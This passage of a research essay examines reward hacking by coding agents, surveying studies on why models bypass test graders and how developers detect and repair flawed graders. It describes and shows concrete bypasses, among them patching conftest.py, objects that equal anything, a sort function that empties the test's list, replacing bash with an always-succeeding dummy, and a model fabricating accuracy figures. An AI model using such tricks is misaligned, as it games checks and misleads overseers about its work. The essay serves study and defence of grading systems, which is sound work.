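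They classified a run as collapsed if the final model passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. They classified it as hacking if the pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above the pass rate on all tests, and as honest otherwise.

| Result after 120 steps | No detector penalty | Detector penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |

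Without the penalty, most runs learned to hack, but two stopped solving anything. The model from the one honest run passed the visible test on 8% of problems and all the tests on none, so the run counts as honest only because the model passed too rarely for the gap between those rates to be large. With the penalty, two runs hacked, one of them only borderline, with a gap of 33 points.

Suppose the missing experiment used one run for each of its three starting points, and each run had a 70% chance of ending in hacking regardless of the earlier training data. All three runs would end in hacking 34% of the time, and none would 3% of the time. In the remaining 63% of cases, only one or two would, and the researchers could easily attribute to the traces a difference caused by the random seed.

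Even ten runs are not many. If seven of ten runs hack in one condition and two of ten in another, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives a difference at least this large about 7% of the time when the two conditions are really the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need roughly this many runs for each starting point:

| Share of runs that end in hacking | Runs per starting point |
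|---|---|
| 70% against 20% | 15 |
| 70% against 40% | 42 |
| 70% against 50% | 93 |

Jiang and colleagues' larger experiments on Qwen3-8B show the same problem when they measure the share of passing solutions that cheat. With a weak penalty and 16 seeds for each of two detectors, the cheating rates were 29.8% and 38.8%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 36 points lower with the first detector to 18 points higher. With stronger penalties, cheating was rare in nearly every run and the intervals were much narrower. The missing experiment needs a grader that makes hacking possible but not certain, and those are the conditions in which results depend most on the seed.

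The researchers would need to train several models separately for each starting point and do several reinforcement-learning runs from each model. Training on traces involves random choices, so a single model trained on true traces might be unusually good or bad at finding bypasses for reasons unrelated to the traces. Repeating only the reinforcement learning would not capture this variation.

This would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Jiang and colleagues report about 107 seconds per training step for Qwen3-8B, so a 120-step run takes about 3.6 hours. Doing 93 runs for each of three starting points would take about 1,000 hours on one such setup, plus the time to train the starting models. Runs as long as Beigi and colleagues' would take more time, since sustained hacking in theirs began only near step 164. Measuring the number of submissions before the first working bypass could reduce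 the number of runs needed, because it gives more information than whether a run eventually ended in hacking. This measure would also be less affected by GRPO, which can reinforce one lucky early success until the model repeats it regularly.

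## Other explanations: known exploits, training pressure and disposition

Code agents already bypass tests without extra training in execution prediction, so their ability to model test harnesses may not limit how often they do it. They may be reproducing memorised exploits. Reinforcement learning may push them towards any code that passes the tests, particularly on tasks they can't solve. Or models may differ mainly in their disposition to cheat.

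Better grader prediction makes little difference to how often an agent bypasses tests if something else, such as its willingness to do so, is the main limit. Suppose an agent thinks of a working bypass on 90% of tasks, correctly predicts in 80% of those cases that the bypass will pass, and is willing to use 5% of the bypasses it expects to pass. It would bypass the tests on 3.6% of tasks. Perfect prediction would raise this to 4.5%, while doubling the agent's willingness would raise it to 7.2%.

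### Known exploits

Exiting early, returning an object that equals anything and patching `conftest.py` each take a few lines of code, and all three are publicly documented. An agent that remembers these exploits can use them without working out much for itself.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which they trained models in Anthropic's production coding environments and told them about the test bypasses instead of waiting for them to discover these. In one setting, the prompt described the bypasses. In the other, the team first trained the model on invented documents about them, in some versions diluted with ordinary pre-training text, and then on a small set of coding transcripts. The models learned to hack during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. According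 to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the bypasses without documents or prompts.

In the open replication by Golechha and colleagues, models trained on the documents mentioned the specific bypasses 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, and without hints in the prompt, the trained models still hacked at a very low rate, and the original models never did.

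That small difference can matter a great deal once reinforcement learning starts. At one hack in 2,000 attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts contains about 50 hacks to reinforce, compared with none if the rate is zero.

Knowledge wasn't always enough, since the two GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents alone. They did learn when a configuration mistake also left descriptions of the bypasses in the prompt, so they had probably lacked a reason to try.

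*Countdown-Code* tests imitation more directly. The model receives some numbers and has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, an honest answer is `3 * 5 + 7`. The puzzle is in `solution.py` and the check is in `test.py`. The model can rewrite both files, so it can change the target to 15 and submit `3 + 5 + 7`, or make the check always return `True`.

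The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these (some 190) passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers fine-tuned other models on these solutions and then trained them with GRPO on new problems.

Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, most of the other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%. Among models of that size, only Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The two runs differed mainly in those roughly 190 examples, which is good evidence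 that the examples caused the hacking.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the check in `test.py`, a method from the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the target instead. Imitation therefore influenced both how often the model cheated and which bypass it used.

The behaviour also spread to HumanEval, where the researchers showed models up to three tests and hid the rest. These are the shares of solutions passing the visible tests that a monitoring model judged to be hacks:

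| Model | Original | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

A loss of programming skill would also raise these rates, by reducing the number of honest passes. But if Qwen2.5-Coder-7B originally had 4 hacks and 96 honest passes, its honest passes would have to fall to about 6 for the same 4 hacks to make up 41% of passes, so at least some of the rise probably reflects more hacking. The hacks on HumanEval consisted of stored answers to visible tests, so memory of the trick from Countdown can't explain them. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. Storing visible answers takes almost no test-harness modelling, so this result doesn't support the dual-use argument either.

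An agent may not need to remember a bypass if another agent supplies it. Hu and colleagues took two models that had learned to hack as programmers and had them write plain-language plans for other models to carry out. When the model that favoured `conftest.py` was the planner, every coder model they tested produced some hacks. In the version where both agents could revise their work after a failure, Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 40.9% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. With an ordinary planner, no coder exceeded 1%. Hacks also spread through a shared memory in which agents could consult each other's past submissions and results.

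In all these experiments, the model got the bypass from documents, prompts, examples or other agents. They show that knowing a bypass is enough to exploit a grader with the matching weakness, but they don't test the search for a bypass, which is where predicting the grader would help. If Claude really struggled to find the bypasses unaided, the search is a serious obstacle for some models.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning alone, in a varied set of coding environments, and never told the models that bypasses existed. Both models found their first bypasses fairly easily, although the researchers had ordered the environments to encourage exploration. GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack without the documents, though it had failed to learn from them in the UK replication. The environments and training methods must explain much of the difference. The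 bypasses it found included early exit and objects that compare as equal to anything, so it may have remembered some of them from its original training.

### Training pressure

Reinforcement learning rewards agents for passing tests, and this pressure may explain more of the hacking than any particular skill does. Thaman compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pre-training data. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of evaluations (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

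The overall difference is much too large to be due to chance. A breakdown by type of task shows the same pattern, but some of its figures are hard to reconcile with the sample size. For example, V3's rate on data-processing tasks is 0.4%, but a single exploit in ten instances of six steps each would give a rate of 1.7%.

Models from other developers fit the pattern too. GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, compared with 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3, two models with much more reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that this kind of training substantially increased exploitation across eight settings, five of which didn't involve code. A larger reasoning budget increased exploitation only weakly. If the main obstacle were working out how to cheat, a larger budget should have increased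 exploitation more, unless the models used the extra reasoning to find honest solutions.

Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational. The two models differ in all of their later training, so V3's fine-tuning may have taught restraint that R1-Zero never learned. If so, training pressure and disposition would each explain part of the gap.

One of R1-Zero's exploits also depended on modelling a grader. R1-Zero was asked to build a machine-learning model and report its accuracy in several forms. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures, submitted an empty model file, and passed the automated checks. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero prone to such exploits, but R1-Zero found this one by working out what would pass the script's checks.

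#### Hard tasks

Pressure to cheat should be greatest where honest attempts fail. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but kept the opportunities for exploitation the same. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploitation rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

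Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in text-based games. They gave models a simulated file system containing a hidden solution and game code with a planted bug, then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten runs. The hacks were no easier to find in the harder games, so greater skill at finding them can't explain the increase.

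*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined 20 real software tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, near the limit of what models can do. Gui chose tasks on which repeated attempts had earned very different rewards. Eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, tried each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. The agents could read files but not change them, the sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits from the project history.

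Nearly every model looked for the existing fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt stalled. Some searched Git's internal storage for deleted commits, then the whole disk. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model did this. The other two tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, had some of the least variable rewards. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered only one flag, for inspecting installed packages during a build repair, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

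This fits the idea that models cheat most at the edge of their ability, but the evidence is weaker than Thaman's. Variable reward isn't the same as difficulty, since reward doesn't vary on a task that models always fail. Gui also selected every task for high variation, so the study has no proper comparison group of easy or hopeless tasks. And searching for an existing fix is an attempt to recover the answer, not to bypass the tests.

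Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but the study doesn't test this. One DeepSeek run is consistent with that explanation. The agent reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and reset it to an earlier state, so the fix might still be there. That is a reasonable belief about benchmarks in general, but it was wrong about this one.

Models that rarely cheat at first can also start cheating after a failure. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the `conftest.py` hacks in Hu and colleagues' reference code on its first attempt. Given ten references, it hacked in 24.9% of the cases where that attempt failed and it could try again. The failure message may have added pressure, but it also included details of how pytest was running the code, so better information about the grader could partly explain the increase.

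#### Easier honest solutions

If difficulty drives hacking, anything that makes honest solutions easier could reduce it, including training in execution prediction. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how. Let *h* be the share of honest attempts that pass. In a large group with a few bypasses that always work, each bypass scores approximately √((1 − h) / h):

| Honest attempts that pass | Score of a rare bypass that always works |
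|---|---|
| 10% | +3.0 |
| 50% | +1.0 |
| 90% | +0.33 |

Raising the success rate of honest attempts from 10% to 50% cuts the reinforcement of each bypass to a third. The reinforcement is still positive, so training still favours the bypass, but more slowly. If the bypass works only 80% of the time, training favours honest attempts once more than 80% of them pass. Execution prediction might make honest attempts more successful, which would weaken the preference for bypasses, but it might also make bypasses more reliable, which would strengthen it.

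Hu and colleagues derive a similar result for hacks that spread between agents. Each agent sees *k* passing submissions by earlier agents. Let θ be the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and *u* its success rate when none are. While hacks are rare, their share of passing submissions changes at each step by a factor of

R = k × θ / u.

With five references and θ at 4%, R is 0.4 for an agent that solves half its tasks, so hacks die out. For an agent that solves a tenth of its tasks, R is 2, so hacks double at each step. Hacks spread less when the agent solves more tasks honestly, because the honest solutions dilute them. Hu and colleagues saw the same effect when one agent combined several others' submissions into a final answer. Hacks often survived into that answer if no honest submission had passed, but almost never if one had.

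Execution prediction may not make it much easier to solve tasks honestly. In Meta's comparison of small models, the traces and trajectories raised the share of software issues solved by only a few points, which would reduce hacking only slightly. A model that can solve a task may also stop doing so. *Countdown-Code* describes models that could find correct expressions but switched to hacks during training because the hacks earned the same reward with less effort.

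### Disposition

Some models rarely cheat even when they know how. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a long and mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, and a secure grader for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

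The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13:

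| Model | Exploits used when asked to look for them | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were equally good at finding exploits on request, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often unprompted, so skill can't explain the difference. Thaman found a similar contrast between models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks with no exploits, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited 11.8%. Beigi and colleagues' model mostly stopped hacking when the reward changed, though it could still explain the bypasses.

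However, disposition doesn't seem to be fixed for a given model. Wu and Tang's two Qwen3 models readily learned to rewrite the tests when a single trick always worked. EleutherAI's problems had no such trick. If the 26 exploit types are equally common, a trick that works on only one type fails on about 96% of problems, so GRPO has much less to reinforce. Qwen may therefore have been slow to learn hacking partly because exploits were hard to find. EleutherAI suspects a related cause, that Qwen models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another.

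A model's willingness to cheat can also depend on the exploit, so measuring it with a single number would hide these differences. In Roth and colleagues' games, GLM-5.1 read a file containing its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but in only 5.7% tried to alter what its opponent saw. o3 read the hidden solution in 29.1% of the relevant runs but never read its opponent's instructions.

A low hack rate may also mean that a model hasn't found the exploit yet. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. This could be partly because the runs with an early hack were more prone to hacking from the start. But if finding an exploit once can lead a model to keep using it, a skill that helps the model find it sooner could have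 a large effect on the hack rate.

### Unfamiliar and repaired graders

A defender of the dual-use argument can reply that recall works only on graders with familiar weaknesses. Suppose the designer of the toy sorting grader has prevented all the well-known bypasses. To test many random lists without storing the answers, the designer computes each expected answer during the test:

```python
xs = [3, 1, 2]
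answer = sort_list(xs)
assert answer == sorted(xs)
```

This has a new weakness, which an agent could exploit with a function that doesn't sort anything:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    xs.clear()
    return []
```

Python gives the function the test's own list, not a copy. The function empties that list and returns an empty one. The test then sorts the emptied list, gets `[]`, and passes the function because the two lists match. The bypass works on every input, so randomising the lists doesn't prevent it. But if the designer computes the expected answer one line earlier, before calling `sort_list`, the same function fails. An agent has to follow the order of execution to tell the two graders apart. EleutherAI's collection includes an exploit of this type and describes it as relatively difficult for the best open coding models.

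Training on line-by-line traces like CWM's should be especially useful here, because a trace of this test would show `xs` changing to an empty list after the call.

Most of the evidence for the rival explanations comes from easier cases:

| Evidence | What was new to the model | Bearing on unfamiliar graders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study and Golechha and colleagues' replication | The programming problems, but not the bypasses | None, since documents or prompts described each bypass |
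| *Countdown-Code* | HumanEval as a setting | Little, because storing visible answers works on many graders |
| Hu and colleagues | The programming problems | None, since other agents supplied the same three bypasses |
| Thaman | The tasks and their checking scripts | Some, especially where agents read a script or faced a hardened environment |
| Roth and colleagues | The games' files and planted bugs | Little, because many of the hacks only required reading a file |
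| Gui | The software tasks and a sandbox without leaks | Little, because the agents were looking for the answer |
| EleutherAI | Exploit types left out of fine-tuning | Direct, though the models may have known some from earlier training |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Whole environments left out of training | The most direct |

In Thaman's hardened environments, stricter checks, protected files, randomised intermediate results and reduced file access cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Agents that had lost their usual shortcuts rarely found new ones. This fits the claim that recalled exploits fail on repaired graders, but the repairs may have left very few exploits to find. The agents also weren't trained in these environments, so they couldn't learn from repeated failures.

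Yudelson and Ivanov's agents found at least one bypass that the researchers hadn't expected. One training environment used many kinds of test, which the researchers thought no single trick could defeat. All the tests had in common was that each was a command that exited with status 0 if and only if it succeeded. Both models learned to replace programs such as `bash`, which ran the commands, with a dummy that always exited with 0. This bypass depends on how the harness runs the tests, but the researchers don't establish whether the models deduced it or found it by trial and error.

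In environments they hadn't trained in, the same models attempted hacks and succeeded at them more often than before, but less consistently than the researchers had expected. Some failures happened because the model misunderstood what would earn reward from the grader, and better test-harness modelling should help with those. More often, the model tried its first idea and stopped. In a maze task, it could have found the file that computed its reward and seen how to exploit it. It succeeded on the few occasions when it looked, but usually it didn't look, so being able to predict what the code would do couldn't help it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a small penalty for long outputs during training may have discouraged exploration.

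EleutherAI's results suggest that the main obstacle to exploitation differs between models. Asking Qwen 3 32B to look for exploits raised its exploit rate by more than 30 points, so its low rate without the request was mostly due to disposition. The same request raised GPT-OSS 20B's rate by only about ten points, and the model still missed about 65% of the unfamiliar exploits, so its larger obstacle was finding them. Better execution prediction could help with some of those, but only if the model had thought of the right idea and misjudged whether it would work.

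## Using the same skill to check code and repair graders

An agent that can predict how code runs can check its own programs for mistakes before submitting them. Developers can use the same skill to find flaws in a grader or to recognise bypasses among submissions that passed. Whether execution-prediction training does more good than harm depends partly on how well these uses work.

### Checking one's own code

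In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate programs and then used the simulations to choose between candidate solutions. They recorded runs of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest programs, produced plain-language explanations of these runs in much the same way as Meta did for CWM, and fine-tuned the models on the explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a contest program and an input and scoring its prediction of what the program would print +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

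Adding the explanations to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on CruxEval output prediction from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The advantage shrank once the models were also trained on output prediction with reinforcement learning. After that training, the smaller model scored 66.4% on contest programs from LiveCodeBench with the explanations and 57.1% without them, and the larger one scored 79.7% with them and 75.7% without.

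Each contest problem has one to four public tests, which the model can read, and a larger set of private tests. To choose a solution, the model writes several candidates and predicts what each will print on the public inputs. It doesn't see the expected outputs while simulating, so they can't bias its predictions. A simple comparison then counts how many predictions match the expected outputs, and the candidate with the most matches becomes the submission, with ties broken at random. Maimon and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.5 percentage points in correct solutions, although their results section gives a range of 2 to 8. Running the public tests instead of simulating them did slightly better.

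This rule removes programs that fail the public tests, but it doesn't distinguish a correct program from a bypass. On the toy sorting task, it would reject `return xs` and then choose at random between `return sorted(xs)` and the function that fills in whole numbers. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, 10% pass only the public tests and 50% fail them. With a perfect simulator and plenty of candidates, the share of correct submissions doubles to 80%, but the share of bypasses also doubles, to 20%.

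A second experiment shows a similar effect. Maimon and colleagues trained a version of CWM to revise its program after simulating the public tests:

| CWM on one set of contest problems | Pass public tests | Pass private tests |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| After revision with simulated results | 82.5% | 63.2% |
| After revision with real results | 86.1% | 65.3% |

Revision improved the programs, but the gap between the two pass rates grew from 9 points to 19. The gap was just as large with real results as with simulated ones, so it probably came from the thin public tests rather than from errors in the simulation. Most of these false passes may be ordinary mistakes.

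The extra training was necessary. CWM as Meta released it correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time on this set, compared with 80.2% after training. The same revision procedure lowered the released model's success rate by 4.8 points. So far the method works only on single-file contest programs, and the models still struggle to simulate difficult arithmetic.

*World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* applies the idea to real projects. Its system, WorldRepair, proposes patches for slow Python code and uses CWM to predict their test results. On 12,847 optimisations from 1,847 repositories, it ranked the best patch first 77.8% of the time and reduced the resources needed to run tests by 72.1%. Its predictions matched the real results 91.7% of the time. Its false discovery rate was 4.9%, which normally means that about one in twenty approved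 patches failed.

That is much better than CWM's 58% accuracy in Bogomolov and Zharov's study of real tests. The mix of patches may explain part of the difference, because high agreement is easy to reach when most patches pass.

### Attacking a grader in order to repair it

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to attack a benchmark before anyone relies on its scores. They started by sorting known incidents into eight kinds of flaw, such as running the agent and grader in the same environment or leaving the answers where the agent can read them. BenchJack then works in three stages:

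1. It maps the benchmark, including the code that computes the score, the files that define each task, and every point where the agent's output enters the grader.
2. It checks this map against the eight kinds of flaw, with help from tools that search for risky commands. It records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
3. It builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, then revises it to raise the score without solving the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

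The first two stages require test-harness modelling. In the third, BenchJack can check its predictions by running the grader, so it doesn't need to get them right the first time.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of risk because one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than twenty that affect one task each.

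A second coding agent receives the exploit and the list of flaws, then changes the grader to repair the benchmark. BenchJack then attacks the new version. After one round, almost none of the original exploits still worked, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, where a submitted `conftest.py` could change the test results, remained highly exploitable.

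Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks where repairs had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the grader. When the agent and grader run in the same process, small repairs are easy to get around, so the designer has to move the grader out of that process.

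A result of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, so a better attacker might still succeed. These figures also don't show whether the repaired graders still accept correct solutions.

### Finding weak tests from the submissions that pass

BenchJack is best suited to flaws in the harness. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, look for missing tests by auditing submissions that passed. For each submission, their system, TestJack, goes through five steps:

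1. It makes three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The last copy shows which tests would pass even if the agent did nothing.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
3. It searches the submission for stored answers, code that the tests never run, and requirements that the submission may violate.
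4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test has to pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission.
5. A second agent compares the new test with the task description and rejects it if it demands anything that the description doesn't require.

On the toy task, TestJack could detect that no assertion covers a list with a gap and write a test for `[10, 2]`. The reference solution, `return sorted(xs)`, passes this test, and the function that fills in whole numbers fails it, so the designer can add the test to the grader. If the task description is unclear, the designer should clarify the wording instead.

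Yao and colleagues applied this to submissions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Rejected by TestJack | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
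| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

Some of the rejected submissions look like deliberate bypasses. On one DeepSWE task, a Gemini 3.1 Pro submission cut off part of a compressed file because the tests checked only that it was smaller than another file. The result was no longer a valid compressed file. Other submissions had missed an unusual case, so the 34.4% estimates how many passes were wrong, not how many agents cheated.

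A cheaper version audits up to three submissions per task and runs each confirmed test on all the other submissions for that task. On three of the benchmarks, it caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected and cost 84.6% less. However, only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. The published figures imply that it rejected about 950 of the 1,666 submissions that the full audit had cleared. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions. Using these tests as a training grader without further review could penalise many correct programs.

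### Grading practice at Reflection AI

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company protects its graders. Beam is an open-weight model that it trained with reinforcement learning on software, terminal and other tasks.

Reflection AI did much of the work before training. For each terminal task, it required the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing to earn zero in all five. It then gave an adversarial agent a list of known reward hacks and asked it to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection AI discarded every task on which this agent succeeded. For software tasks, another agent listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then tried to write incorrect programs that would pass the tests.

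Discarding a task is much easier than repairing its grader. Reflection AI could discard tasks because it started with several million and needed only the best of them, nearly one million. The maintainers of a small benchmark have less freedom to discard tasks.

During training, Reflection AI applied each software patch in a separate environment so that changes to the agent's own environment couldn't affect the grader. It also removed later commits and leftover files that might reveal the reference solution. A judge model then examined submissions that passed. If it identified a reward hack, the submission received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection AI updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new hacks, and removed some of the affected tasks.

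These layers are useful because no single one is reliable. If the judge catches 60% of successful bypasses, a successful bypass still earns reward 40% of the time, which is enough for training to favour it on hard tasks. Beam's training also included over 100 million attempts across all types of task, so a bypass that turns up once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times.

### Recognising bypasses

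How well a model detects reward hacks depends partly on which records it can compare. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with TRACE, their benchmark of synthetic records of agents at work, 268 with reward hacks and 249 without. Models judged the records one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it could compare them. Deshpande and colleagues describe the higher figure as the share of hacks detected, but they define the score as macro F1, which also penalizes false alarms. Under the usual definition of macro F1, random guessing on this mix of records would score about 50%, so 45% is a poor result.

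Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the hacks. This is surprising because it was among the strongest models at programming and had written the records itself. Evidently, a model that can write a bypass may still fail to recognise one. When the records were shown in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 points, the largest improvement of any model.

Some successful detections did depend on predicting execution. In one case, a model reasoned that a test "will ALWAYS pass because it's comparing identical values". Other judges were misled by the conversation around the code, accepting a hack because the simulated user had accepted it or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. A better understanding of Python would help judges predict what a test will do, but it would not prevent these errors.

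The models were also better at naming the type of hack when honest records made up more of the group. This is a concern for training because hacks can become more common over time. If all eight attempts at a task use the same bypass, the judge has no honest attempt to compare them with. A developer could include the reference solution in each group, though TRACE doesn't test whether that would help.

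These results come from models available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The judges in TRACE also read a record without running the code. A judge that could run new tests, as TestJack does, would have much stronger evidence.

### Whether defence gains more than attack

Predicting graders may help the developer more than the agent, mainly because the developer acts first. A developer can read the entire grader, run it as often as necessary and repair it before the agent earns any reward. An agent usually sees less of the grader, and separating the agent from the grader can remove many bypasses at once.

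The counterargument is that the developer has to find every serious flaw, while the agent needs only one. Suppose a grader has five exploitable flaws, and the developer's auditing model has the same chance of spotting each one. The table shows how often the agent finds at least one flaw that the audit missed. In the middle column, the agent is as skilled as the auditing model and gets one chance to spot each flaw. In the last column, it eventually finds every remaining flaw through trial and error.

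| Chance of spotting each flaw | Agent relies on prediction | Agent finds surviving flaws by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 76% | 97% |
| 90% | 38% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% |

If trial and error would reveal the flaws to the agent anyway, better prediction mostly helps the developer. If the agent has few attempts, a moderate improvement in prediction can increase the risk, because the agent starts finding flaws that the audit still misses. The table treats the flaws as independent. In practice, an auditor and an agent built from the same model would probably overlook many of the same flaws, which lowers the risk in the middle column but not in the last one.

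Repairing a grader before training also works better for flaws in the harness than for missing tests. BenchJack could find harness flaws without seeing any other agent's work. But when TestJack wrote new tests before looking at any submissions, they caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit rejected. Adding audits of a few submissions raised this to 72.4%. Developers therefore need to keep auditing during training, by which time some bypasses may already have earned reward. Acting quickly is important because Beigi and colleagues' model soon returned to hacking after a period of accurate grading.

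The cost of an audit may matter as much as the auditor's skill. The cheaper version of TestJack cost about $4,000 for 128 tasks, or roughly $32 each, so auditing a million training tasks at that price would cost about $32 million. But the agent searches for bypasses as a by-product of training that the developer is already paying for. If better prediction made audits cheaper, it could help defenders even without finding new kinds of flaw.

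None of these studies directly measures whether execution-prediction training helps attackers or defenders more. To find out, researchers would have to give the improved model to the attacker alone, to the defender alone and then to both. BenchJack used Claude Code for both attack and repair, so its results show how far repairs can go when the two sides have similar ability.

### When the predictor becomes the grader

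To save time on slow tasks, developers might reward an agent based on a predicted result, perhaps from a world reward model. The predictor would then be a grader with its own errors, and the agent could learn to exploit them during training.

A low average error rate isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose a predictor approves 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, but always approves one rare kind of wrong program. An agent that solved every task correctly would be rewarded 95% of the time, but one that always submitted the rare kind would be rewarded every time, so training would favour the wrong programs.

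Such programs could be quite simple. Bogomolov and Zharov suspected that models predict passes partly from the names and comments in code. An agent might learn to add a comment saying that `sort_list` returns a sorted list, which wouldn't affect how the code runs but might make a predictor more likely to predict a pass. The developer could remove comments before using the predictor, but other errors, such as CWM's trouble with certain strings, are harder to avoid. A test-harness model that predicted the predictor's mistakes would be useful to the agent, even if it didn't model pytest at all.

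Maimon and colleagues' results don't show how serious this problem would be, because in the runs they report, the model trained with real execution feedback and used its own simulations only afterwards. WorldRepair's 4.9% false discovery rate comes from ranking patches, and it could rise if an agent were trained to get its patches approved.

Occasional real tests would help only if the penalty for failing them were large enough. If the developer runs real tests on 10% of approved submissions, and an approved submission normally earns a reward of 1, the penalty must be at least 9 for an approved wrong program to earn no more on average than an ordinary failure, which earns 0. A penalty that large would also punish correct programs heavily whenever a real test was faulty.

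It is safer to use the predictor to decide which submissions to run and to give rewards only for real results. This fits WorldRepair's recommendation that simulation complement real tests. A wrong prediction can still waste a run or screen out a good program, but it can't by itself earn a reward for a wrong program.
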